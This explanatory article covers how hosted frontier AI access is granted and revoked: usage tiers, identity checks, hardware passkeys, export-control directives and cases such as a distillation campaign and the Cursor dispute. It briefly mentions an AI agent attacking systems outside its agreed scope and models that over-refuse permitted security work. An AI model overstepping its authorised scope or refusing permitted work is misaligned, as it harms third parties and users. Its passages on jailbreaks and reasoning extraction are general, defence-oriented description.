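# Withdrawing access to frontier AI: triggers, fairness, enforcement and export-control orders

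## How people get and lose access to a hosted AI model

Most people who use an advanced AI model never hold a copy of it. They use a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Whoever controls the servers can stop serving a given user. Revocation means taking away some or all of the access that a user, an organisation or a group already had. Developers revoke the access of individual accounts that break their rules. On 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic switched off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer after the US Commerce Department sent it a letter (the June directive) about foreign nationals' access to them.

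Basic access to a hosted model is easy to get, but higher levels of access have stricter requirements. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that commercial providers already operate, OpenAI sorts its API customers into six usage tiers, one free and the others open to customers who have paid between $5 and $1,000. The company requires more from users who want to join Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak, which gives vetted users models that refuse fewer security tasks. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should become narrower and more conditional as systems become more capable and potentially harmful, ranging from anonymous use of deliberately limited models to use of frontier models by vetted organisations.

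In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described Fable 5, one of its most advanced models, as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

With every request to a hosted model, the user's app sends text and a credential, such as a sign-in session or an API key, to the provider's servers. The servers check that the credential is valid and that the account may use the model before running it and sending back an answer. The user receives only the answers, not the model, so the provider can revoke access by changing an entry on its own side, and the next request fails. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers that a change to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announced the same day that it was disabling both models.

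Some developers have deliberately used hosted access as a form of control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes companies that kept a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) to themselves by routing all use through an API. It also notes that admitting only a small group of users denies everyone else the harmless uses as well.

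With an open-weight model, the developer publishes those parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer can take down the download page or decline to publish the next version, but it cannot switch off copies already downloaded, because requests to those copies never reach its servers. A cloud company may also host an open-weight model for paying customers. It can cut off those customers, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves. Ansari says that controls that depend on a platform lose their force when a model is open-weight or run locally, and adds that fine-tuning (further training of a copy) can remove safeguards built into the model itself.

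A user who loses access to a hosted model may still be able to find the ability they wanted elsewhere. When OpenAI launched its trusted access programme, it expected that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available from different providers (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

### From one request to the whole model

A developer can restrict access to a model without withdrawing it entirely. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists what a developer with an API can restrict: particular users, how often they may call the model, particular capabilities, particular uses, or all access. The argument for having these options is that customers come to depend on a model, so a developer who can only shut it down completely will hesitate to do so as a precaution.

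The most limited restriction affects a single request. The model may decline to help, or a separate safety system may block the request, slow it or send it to a different model before the first one has finished. Both can happen to OpenAI's customers, even after the company has approved them for Daybreak. Neither is a revocation, because the account keeps its permissions and the next request may go through.

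The provider can also act on a user's whole account. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling, then suspension, then termination. Termination ends the user's harmless uses along with the risky ones.

A downgrade is a partial revocation in which the account stays open but returns to the standard models and safeguards. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes one example. Members of Trusted Access who do not meet the programme's sign-in requirement keep ChatGPT and their old chats, but with the standard level of model access. A tier can also treat models differently. Under Daybreak Blue, the lower of the two levels, approved users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while the more powerful GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Users need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from Astra.

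A downgrade can be hard to notice because the same model may still appear in the menu and answer ordinary questions. OpenAI warns users of one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that neither of these confirms that Daybreak is on. After a downgrade, the model declines more security work, but a user cannot tell from one refusal whether they have run into a safeguard, lost a tier, or forgotten a setting.

Providers also grant access to organisations, and within them to projects and individual API keys. Revoking one key may stop a single program, but removing the whole organisation's access cuts off everyone in it, including employees who had nothing to do with the problem.

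A provider can restrict access by where its users are, as OpenAI does by not offering Daybreak in every region. It can also restrict where the computation runs. GPT-6.1 Terra does not support processing in the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI points out that this has nothing to do with the user's physical location. Restrictions by nationality are a third kind, and a provider can't determine citizenship from an internet address, which gives a rough location, or a payment card, which gives a billing country. The June directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

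Anthropic responded to it with the broadest withdrawal of access available, a model-wide suspension, which switches a model off for all its users regardless of what any of them did. The company's other models stayed available. When a company retires an old model in the ordinary way, by contrast, it gives customers a date and a replacement. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it will remove its preview model GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027 and tells customers to move to a newer model before then.

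Rejecting a new applicant also differs from revoking access, because the applicant loses nothing they already had. This is the case when OpenAI rejects an API customer's documents because the portrait on the ID does not match the selfie. Someone whose access the provider revokes may have built months of work on it. A Daybreak member who loses access over account security, however, is for practical purposes a new applicant afterwards. They have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

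### Jailbreaks

Controls on single requests are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards very broadly, from narrow ones, which extract some information in particular circumstances. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the June directive arrived. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal ones eventually. These are a developer's statements about its own product, though the second is unfavorable to it.

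Anthropic relies on monitoring to detect and stop attacks that get past the model's refusals. A government that doubts whether this is enough can restrict access to the entire model. Anthropic understood a reported jailbreak to be the reason for the June directive.

### What an identity check proves

Identity verification normally happens once. The applicant shows a government document, often with a selfie, and the provider confirms who is behind the account. Anthropic asks for the physical document, does not accept photocopies or digital IDs, and may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone (*Identity verification on Claude*).

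Authentication happens at each sign-in. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as proving possession and control of something bound to the account. A password qualifies, but a fake website can trick its owner into typing it. A hardware security key is a small device that holds a passkey, a sign-in credential that nobody can copy off the device or hand to a fake site. The device uses a private key to sign a piece of data, and the provider checks the signature with the matching public key.

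OpenAI can suspend a Daybreak member's access because their security-key setup does not qualify, even while the member remains identity-verified. The company still knows whose account it is, but it lacks good assurance that the owner is the one using it today. A thief who took over the account would also take over the verified status its owner got by showing a passport. Even the key has limits, because it shows that its holder is signing in, and an owner can lend it to a friend.

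Neither check shows what the person intends. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching software or from someone planning to break into it. Providers therefore keep monitoring what people do after checking their passports. Anthropic's verification page lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the reasons it can ban a user who has passed verification. At most, verification makes it harder for a banned person to return under a new email address.

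### Who can make the cut

Often a cloud reseller, rather than the developer, decides who can use a hosted model. Many companies buy models through these resellers, which run their own access controls. Amazon's cloud service controls access account by account, and Google's has special consent and revocation procedures for some of the models it resells, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, according to Ansari.

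The customer's own administrator also controls access. On OpenAI's API, the owner of an organisation switches Daybreak on for each project, and the owner of a single project cannot. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a workspace owner assigns the roles. Administrators can grant only what OpenAI has approved for the organisation, and employees cannot use it until an administrator turns it on. Anyone in this chain of approval can also remove a user's access, so an employee who loses a model may need to talk to a colleague rather than OpenAI.

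A government can't cut off access to a hosted model itself, so it orders the company hosting the model to do it. In the June case, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export control system, and three of that system's terms matter here.

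The National Law Review defines an export licence as BIS's official permission to export an item that the rules do not let move freely. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, this counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in a California office may be an export to Brazil. BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell a company that a specified activity now needs a licence. The letter binds only that company, and BIS (2024) warns that ignoring one can bring administrative or criminal penalties.

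None of these definitions explicitly covers a person typing questions to a model on someone else's server, and how far they apply to that case is a separate legal question.

### Where the positions divide

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes every withdrawal of access. Anthropic objected to the June directive but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it acts through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The parties disagree about who should decide, and about whether a developer judging its customers needs less supervision than a government judging a developer.

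Disputes over access are also about evidence. Either side can check whether an account has a qualifying security key, but it takes judgement to decide whether a string of requests shows bad intent or whether a narrow jailbreak makes a model dangerous. The more a decision rests on judgement, the more it matters whether the person learns the reason, who hears the appeal, and how long they go without the model in the meantime. Anthropic offers banned users an appeal form. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

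Cutting off a user may also fail. Ansari finds commercial versions of most of these controls in use today, but rates their readiness only for cases where the provider cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. A determined user may borrow an account, switch to another company's model or download an open one. If so, the people who stay cut off are mostly those who followed the rules.

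## What triggers a loss of access

Users lose access to hosted models for six main reasons. The provider may detect misuse, find a lapse in an account's security or eligibility, or object to where a customer is based or who owns it. It may also fall out with a business partner, act on a government order, or make a mistake.

Some of these triggers depend on what the user did (conduct) and others on what the user is (status). A person who asks a model to help break into a bank's network loses access for conduct. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent can lose access for status, even if its staff used the model only to tidy spreadsheets. People accused of misconduct can dispute the facts or change their behaviour, but a subsidiary usually can't choose its parent, so the fairness of cutting it off has to be argued on other grounds.

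| Trigger and case | Who decided | Notice | What users lost | Way back | Conduct or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected misuse: campaign to extract OpenAI models' hidden reasoning, July 2026 | OpenAI | None reported | Some or all of an account's access | Appeal to OpenAI | Conduct |
| Security or eligibility: security-key rule for Trusted Access, 2026 | OpenAI | A published condition of membership | The extra cyber access (a downgrade) | Fix the setup, verify identity again, reapply | Status, but the user can change it |
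| Location or ownership: Anthropic's ownership rule, 4 September 2025 | Anthropic | No period stated | All Anthropic services | No appeal stated; ownership would have to change | Status |
| Commercial conflict: OpenAI and Cursor, 28 August 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days | New models; existing ones stayed in the end | New contract, 2 December 2026 | Status, justified by the new owner's past conduct |
| Government order: June directive, 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Same day | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone | Government eased the restrictions from late June | Status (nationality) |
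| Provider's error: mistaken removals, August 2026 | The provider, unintentionally | None | Access that users had a right to | Correction by the provider | Neither |

The government began to ease the June directive within weeks. In late June it let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. DW reported that the government eased the directive for both the Fable and Mythos models around the start of July.

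### Misuse

In July 2026 OpenAI shut down what it called a coordinated campaign to copy its models' reasoning. The models write out their reasoning step by step in a record that OpenAI does not show to users. Competitors want that record for distillation, the training of one model on another's output. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the campaign started quietly on 1 July and surged on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI then traced a related group of more than 15,000 users and had stopped all the group's activity by 28 July. It suspended or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and passed its findings to other developers and to government contacts.

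Those figures work out to fewer than four requests per account during the surge. A reviewer looking at only one account would have had very little evidence, so OpenAI presumably judged the accounts as a group. That may be the only practical way to catch a campaign like this, but it means an account's links to other accounts count as evidence against it. The figures come from OpenAI itself, and Infobae doesn't report how many accounts OpenAI suspended rather than restricted, or how many it later restored.

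A month earlier, OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. It also told the US authorities, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026). The accusation was about conduct, so if OpenAI had evidence against each user, this was an ordinary misuse case. If it had evidence against only a few, the rest lost access largely because of their status as Alibaba affiliates.

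The definition of misuse can also change. OpenAI's new usage policies, published on 21 October 2026 and effective from 20 November, explicitly prohibit using its models or their answers to train competing AI systems. They also prohibit supplying labels, scores, rankings or corrections for that purpose, commissioning the work, or doing it for someone else. The July suspensions came before this wording, so OpenAI must have relied on older rules for them.

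Under the same revision, services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval, including model routers, which connect customers to a choice of models. An app that builds a model into its own features does not need approval on that basis alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Routers that were already operating had 30 days to get approval, even if they had done nothing wrong.

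### Security and eligibility

Members of Trusted Access can lose their extra access without any misuse, for instance because they lack a qualifying security key. This is a mild status trigger, since the member can get a key.

Customers can also become ineligible over paperwork. Enterprise customers join under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, in which they promise that everything on their application form is true. The form asks about the organisation, its main contact and what it plans to do with the models. A customer that fails to tell OpenAI in writing when any of this changes has materially breached the contract. Read literally, that includes a company that forgets to report that its contact person has left. OpenAI may never act on so small a lapse, but the wording would allow it to.

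Customers may give access only to staff who need it. They may not share the approved credentials with outsiders, and they are responsible for all use of those credentials, so they are responsible for misuse of a stolen API key even if they did nothing improper with it. Organisations must also be willing to answer further questions from OpenAI after approval, according to the joining requirements in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*.

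The addendum also has conduct rules, which depend heavily on permission. A customer can analyse malware, look for vulnerabilities or plan a simulated attack as long as the work doesn't enable real harm or target live systems without authorisation. A legitimate test of a client's server may become a violation if it is repeated after the client's authorisation expires. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse also includes helping any sanctioned entity, so otherwise harmless conduct can be a violation because of who receives the help.

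### Location and ownership

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would block API traffic from regions it did not support, starting on 9 July. Until then, developers in mainland China could build its models into their own products, even though the Chinese authorities restricted ChatGPT, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese AI firms looking for new clients amid OpenAI API restrictions*. A Chinese company can get around a rule based on location by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country and buying access there.

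On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of places where the company does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. The Financial Times thought it could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. The ban also covers buying Claude through another company's cloud, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported.

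The 50% test is simple for one parent and one subsidiary, but harder to apply when ownership has more layers. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The holding company and the software firm each have a majority owner, but the Chinese company's indirect share of the software firm is only 36%. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the test applies to each layer separately or to the indirect share. Its broader wording about control would probably cover the software firm anyway, though applying that wording requires judgement.

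The rule is also based on where companies are headquartered, not on people's citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works for a French bank can keep using Claude there, while a French citizen who works for Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary can't use it at work. The June directive applied by citizenship, so it would have treated both as foreign nationals.

Anthropic's main argument is that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they will struggle to refuse regardless of what their staff want. This is a prediction about what a government could make a customer do later, so it can apply to customers who have never misbehaved, and a clean record is weak evidence against it. Anthropic also worried that these companies could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American ones. That concern is commercial as well as security-related,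 since Anthropic would be one of the companies facing the competition.

The announcement includes no deadline for existing customers to leave and no appeal procedure. The grounds for an appeal would be narrow anyway, because a company could show that Anthropic had misread its share register, but evidence of harmless use would be irrelevant.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of ties to China's military. The sales were legal because US rules did not broadly cover listed companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026). Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court.

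OpenAI said that it blocked direct access from mainland China but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Google said that its services were available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that prohibit distillation.

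Both sides can cite the Alibaba suspension as evidence. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspected distillation without a ban on every Chinese-owned customer, which is how its policy should work. But OpenAI acted only after the users had had access, and suspending them could not recover the answers they had already collected. The disagreement depends largely on how much a customer can extract before the provider notices. Anthropic's rule avoids that problem only if the company can tell who owns its customers. Anthropic concedes that this ban is hard to enforce, and in early July 2026 it began closing off ways around it, according to InternetUA.

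### Cursor and the change of owner

Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to wind down its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed ending access on 12 November.

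Under its agreement with Cursor, OpenAI had a special right to cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited Musk's other businesses, saying that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after he bought it and that he had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that its upcoming model Astra gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its technology.

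OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule, and praised its team. The trigger was Cursor's change of owner in August, and the misconduct OpenAI cited was by other companies with the same owner. A supplier can reasonably consider an owner's past behaviour when deciding whether to trust a new subsidiary. But xAI also competes with OpenAI, and Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI acted over safety or a business quarrel.

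The wind-down terms were gentle compared with most revocations. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for. During that time, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already offered but get no new ones. OpenAI also told developers they could keep using its models in Cursor after the shutoff, either by entering their own API key and paying OpenAI's normal prices or by running OpenAI's Codex extension inside the tool. Developers were still eligible to use the models and would have lost only a convenient way of buying them.

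Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic and that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. The 5% figure suggests that the damage would have been modest, though Truell had a reason to reassure his customers. His complaint about neutrality applies to commercial triggers in general. A business that builds on another company's model has planned for the consequences of its own behaviour, but perhaps not for a sale that turns its supplier into a rival.

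On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it and set no new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

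OpenAI objected in August that it could not trust Cursor's owner, and Cursor still had the same owner in December. The new protections may have dealt with that problem, and the threat may also have been a way to get a better contract. TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect its purchase and hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Clubic repeated these as guesses. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered while the terms remain secret. The long notice period clearly helped developers, because it gave the companies time to settle before anyone lost a model they were using.

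### What the contracts reserve

Cursor got its 76 days' notice from a custom contract. The Trusted Access addendum has no comparable notice period. Its fifth clause lets OpenAI decide "in its sole discretion" what it needs to do to protect its services or its business, including suspending or ending access without a refund, demanding more documents, and attaching new conditions to continued use. Because the clause covers OpenAI's business and isn't limited to misconduct, OpenAI could invoke it over a customer's conduct, a customer's owner or a commercial dispute.

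The customer also takes on more financial risk than usual. If someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the customer must cover the damages and reasonable legal fees. The liability limits in OpenAI's ordinary services agreement don't apply. The only exemption is for government bodies that cannot legally agree to pay.

OpenAI's general usage policies had softer wording when ConductAtlas' *Access Termination and Appeals Process* archived them in July 2026. OpenAI could withhold access where it "reasonably" believed this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and users could appeal if they thought it had made a mistake. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, calls reasonable belief a subjective threshold and notes that the policy sets no deadline, criteria or procedure for appeals.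 Still, a user can argue that a belief was unreasonable, which is much easier than challenging a decision left to OpenAI's sole discretion. The addendum has no appeal clause of its own, but Trusted Access customers must also follow the usage policies and might be able to appeal under those.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the company's usage policy part of the contract that individual users accept by using the service, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the contract. Ansari found that the policy's steps run from throttling to suspension to termination, which at least allows for a response short of a ban.

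OpenAI thus gives some of its most carefully vetted customers weaker written protection than an ordinary ChatGPT user has. A fast suspension is justified because these customers have models that refuse fewer dangerous requests, and a provider that suspects a stolen account can't wait 76 days. But those are poor reasons to let OpenAI keep the money of a customer who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

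## The case for requiring stronger authentication

OpenAI requires stronger authentication from its vetted cyber customers than from ordinary users, partly because their accounts are more valuable to a thief. Anyone who takes over a Trusted Access account also gains its owner's verified status, so careful vetting offers little protection if a stolen password is enough to sign in.

### What a thief would gain

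A model that refuses too much security work leaves defenders unable to test and patch their systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models on 9 July, calls this overblocking itself a security risk, since attackers can still use other models and older tools. A model that refuses too little helps attackers directly. OpenAI's approach is to refuse less for users it has verified. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

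OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to a request for a working exploit varied with the user's access. The exploit was for a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. For an ordinary user, the safeguards flagged the chat, or GPT-5.5 declined and offered a safer alternative, such as a scanner to find vulnerable versions. For a Trusted Access user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but still declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was previewing with a small group, built a tool for running it against live addresses and broke into a local test service to show that the tool worked.

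Stricter safeguards on ordinary accounts make vetted accounts more valuable to attackers. OpenAI says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, so an attacker who used to get some help from an ordinary account has more reason to steal a vetted one. OpenAI emailed members a similar reason for its security-key rule, that accounts with permissive access attract attackers, according to *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, a blog post by Liu, a member who received the email.

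Judging by an internal OpenAI test, an attacker would gain far more from stealing an account with Daybreak Red access than one with Daybreak Blue. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models in the test completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

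The test understates what Blue offers because it covers only the most aggressive requests. Blue removes a layer of safeguards that also blocks more routine work, such as analysing malware and checking whether a patch works. Still, individuals can now apply only for Blue. OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations, though a few individuals have it as an exception. OpenAI's strictest sign-in rule, the security-key requirement, applies to individuals, so it mostly covers accounts with less added capability than Red provides.

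None of OpenAI's announcements of the rule mentions a stolen Trusted Access account. The case for the rule rests on how such a theft would work and on the fact that people steal every other kind of account. That is enough to justify an easy precaution for the thousands of individuals OpenAI planned to admit, but it would only weakly support a burdensome one.

### How the rule changed during 2026

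On 30 April 2026, OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). It turns off password sign-in and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sign-in sessions, and keeps the user's conversations out of model training. OpenAI designed it for people at higher risk of attack, including journalists, elected officials and political dissidents.

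In the same announcement, OpenAI made the setting compulsory from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access who used its most capable and permissive cyber models. They could comply with software passkeys, which are stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager. Hardware-backed passkeys stayed optional for another three months, although Yubico called them "no longer optional" in its statement on the June rule, carried in Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models*. Yubico makes the YubiKey security keys that OpenAI offers its users at a discount.

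On 9 July, OpenAI tightened the rule, requiring individual members to have hardware-backed passkeys by 1 September or return to default access. On 10 August, it repeated the deadline and applied the requirement to all individual accounts in Daybreak. On 1 September, Yubico (2026) announced that the requirement was live.

In one copy of its help page, OpenAI tells individual users to set up a physical key by 1 September, but in a later copy it gives existing individual users until 1 October. It looks as though OpenAI gave existing members an extra month, rather than setting the September date only for new applicants, because the July announcement was about members keeping access they already had.

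The help page includes no reason for the change. Supply may have been a factor, since Yubico extended the discounted keys to ten more countries, including Japan, Mexico and Egypt, only on 1 September itself, which left members there no time to order one. OpenAI had also removed some members' access by mistake in August and was asking them to verify again. This is guesswork, but either problem would have made a strict deadline awkward.

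The rule seems not to have changed since October, but the models it unlocks have. OpenAI has added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and both keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so a member who bought a key in September gets no extra help from the newest models. OpenAI has loosened one restriction, so a Blue user working in an organisation with Red approval can now get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra.

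### What happens at sign-in

To register a hardware key, the member plugs it into a computer or taps it against a phone, and the key generates a new private key and public key for that one account. OpenAI stores only the public key, so someone who stole all the public keys it holds couldn't use them to sign in.

At each sign-in, OpenAI's server sends a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before. The browser passes the challenge and the site's address to the security key, which looks for a passkey it made for that address. If it has one, the owner touches the key, often after entering a PIN, and the key signs a message that includes the challenge and the address. The server checks the signature against the stored public key. An attacker who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next sign-in has a different challenge.

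Passkeys defeat phishing because they are bound to the site's address. Suppose a member follows a link to a perfect copy of OpenAI's sign-in page at a slightly different address. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, the fake page can even fetch a real challenge from OpenAI and pass it along. This works well against passwords and texted codes, because people will type them into the fake page. With a passkey, the browser reports the fake page's address, the key finds no passkey for that address, and the attacker gets no signature. This check doesn't depend on the member noticing anything, and it is the main protection described in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard.

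But software passkeys also resist phishing, and OpenAI already accepted them in June, so the move to hardware keys added little protection against phishing. Its main effect was to rule out the copying that synced passkeys allow. Phones and password managers commonly sync passkeys through the cloud, so an attacker who breaks into the cloud account may get the passkeys too, and an owner can sometimes share one with a friend.

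OpenAI enforces this requirement through attestation, which verifies that a new passkey is on such a device. During registration, the key signs a statement identifying its model, using a secret that the manufacturer installed. OpenAI checks the signature, which software imitating a security key could not produce. The browser may ask the member's permission to share this information, and OpenAI tells members to allow it. The key's model also needs current certification under FIDO2, the technical standard for these keys. OpenAI currently excludes two products of a certified type by name, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

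Daybreak's requirement is stricter than the underlying setting's. According to OpenAI's help page, *Advanced Account Security*, the setting requires two sign-in methods, at least one of which works across devices, and two software passkeys can be enough. A Daybreak member needs at least one qualifying physical key, and can use a passkey on a phone or a second physical key as the other method.

### Which attacks it stops

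| Attack | Password and texted code | Synced software passkey | Hardware security key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-in page that relays to the real site | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Password bought from a leaked list | Gets the thief halfway | Fails | Fails |
| Break-in to the cloud account that stores passkeys | Doesn't apply | May work | Fails |
| Theft of an open session, or malware on the owner's computer | Works | Works | Works |
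| Owner lends or sells the account | Easy | Often easy | The key has to change hands, or the buyer has to add one |
| Vetted owner misuses the model | Works | Works | Works |

Yubico argues in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that the rule will disrupt criminals who create, validate and resell compromised accounts. Yubico profits from the rule, but its argument is sound for stolen accounts, because disabling passwords leaves thieves with none to sell in bulk.

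The argument is weaker for accounts that criminals open themselves. One security key can hold passkeys for many accounts, and attestation normally identifies the model of the key, not the individual device, so an attacker could probably use one key to open a batch of accounts. The identity check does more to limit this, because each account then needs a real person with a document. It is also hard to stop a willing seller, who can send the key to the buyer by post. Doing so is slow and has to happen one account at a time, so the rule raises the price of resale without ending it.

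Malware is a bigger gap because it can exploit a session after the owner has signed in. The browser keeps a session credential so that the owner doesn't have to tap the key for every message, and malware can copy that credential or use the browser on the infected computer. Advanced Account Security limits this risk with shorter sessions, an email when someone signs in, and a list of active sessions that the owner can close. These measures give a thief less time, but malware still on the computer can do the same after the next sign-in.

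Programs that call a model through the API use an API key, a separate credential that anyone who has it can copy. OpenAI advises customers who think a key has been stolen to delete it quickly, and suggests using separate keys for separate projects so that unusual usage is easier to spot.

A thief could also get into an account through the recovery process. Members save single-use recovery keys in case they lose their devices. A thief can copy a recovery key or trick the owner into revealing it, which isn't possible with a hardware passkey. OpenAI unlocks the account only 48 hours after someone enters a valid key, which presumably gives the owner time to notice. Starting a recovery doesn't by itself remove Trusted Access, so a thief who waits out the delay might keep the extra permissions as long as the account still meets the security requirements.

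No sign-in rule can stop a vetted person who decides to misuse the model. OpenAI writes on the page where organisations request Daybreak that its identity and professional checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. It also warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, where the model does something its user didn't want. For example, a member can sign in properly and start an AI agent that then attacks a system outside the agreed scope. In August, OpenAI responded by pushing customers towards a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run.

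### People who decline, and people who can't comply

A member who declines to use a key keeps ChatGPT but drops to models with standard safeguards. OpenAI still recommends these models for threat modelling, secure code review and patching, so the member can do a fair amount of defensive work. They will meet more refusals in malware analysis, vulnerability triage and incident response. The same downgrade applies to a member who complies at first and then turns off Advanced Account Security or removes their only qualifying key.

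This penalty is mild. In one respect, complying carries a worse risk, because a member who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

The downgrade is harder to defend for people who want to comply and can't. Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts or for accounts on an email domain that a company has claimed. For accounts linked to other kinds of workspace, availability depends on how the administrator set them up. But the key rule still applies to individual Blue users who belong to a ChatGPT Business workspace, so a member could get a reminder to turn on a setting that their account doesn't offer. OpenAI tells people in that position to contact support with a screenshot.

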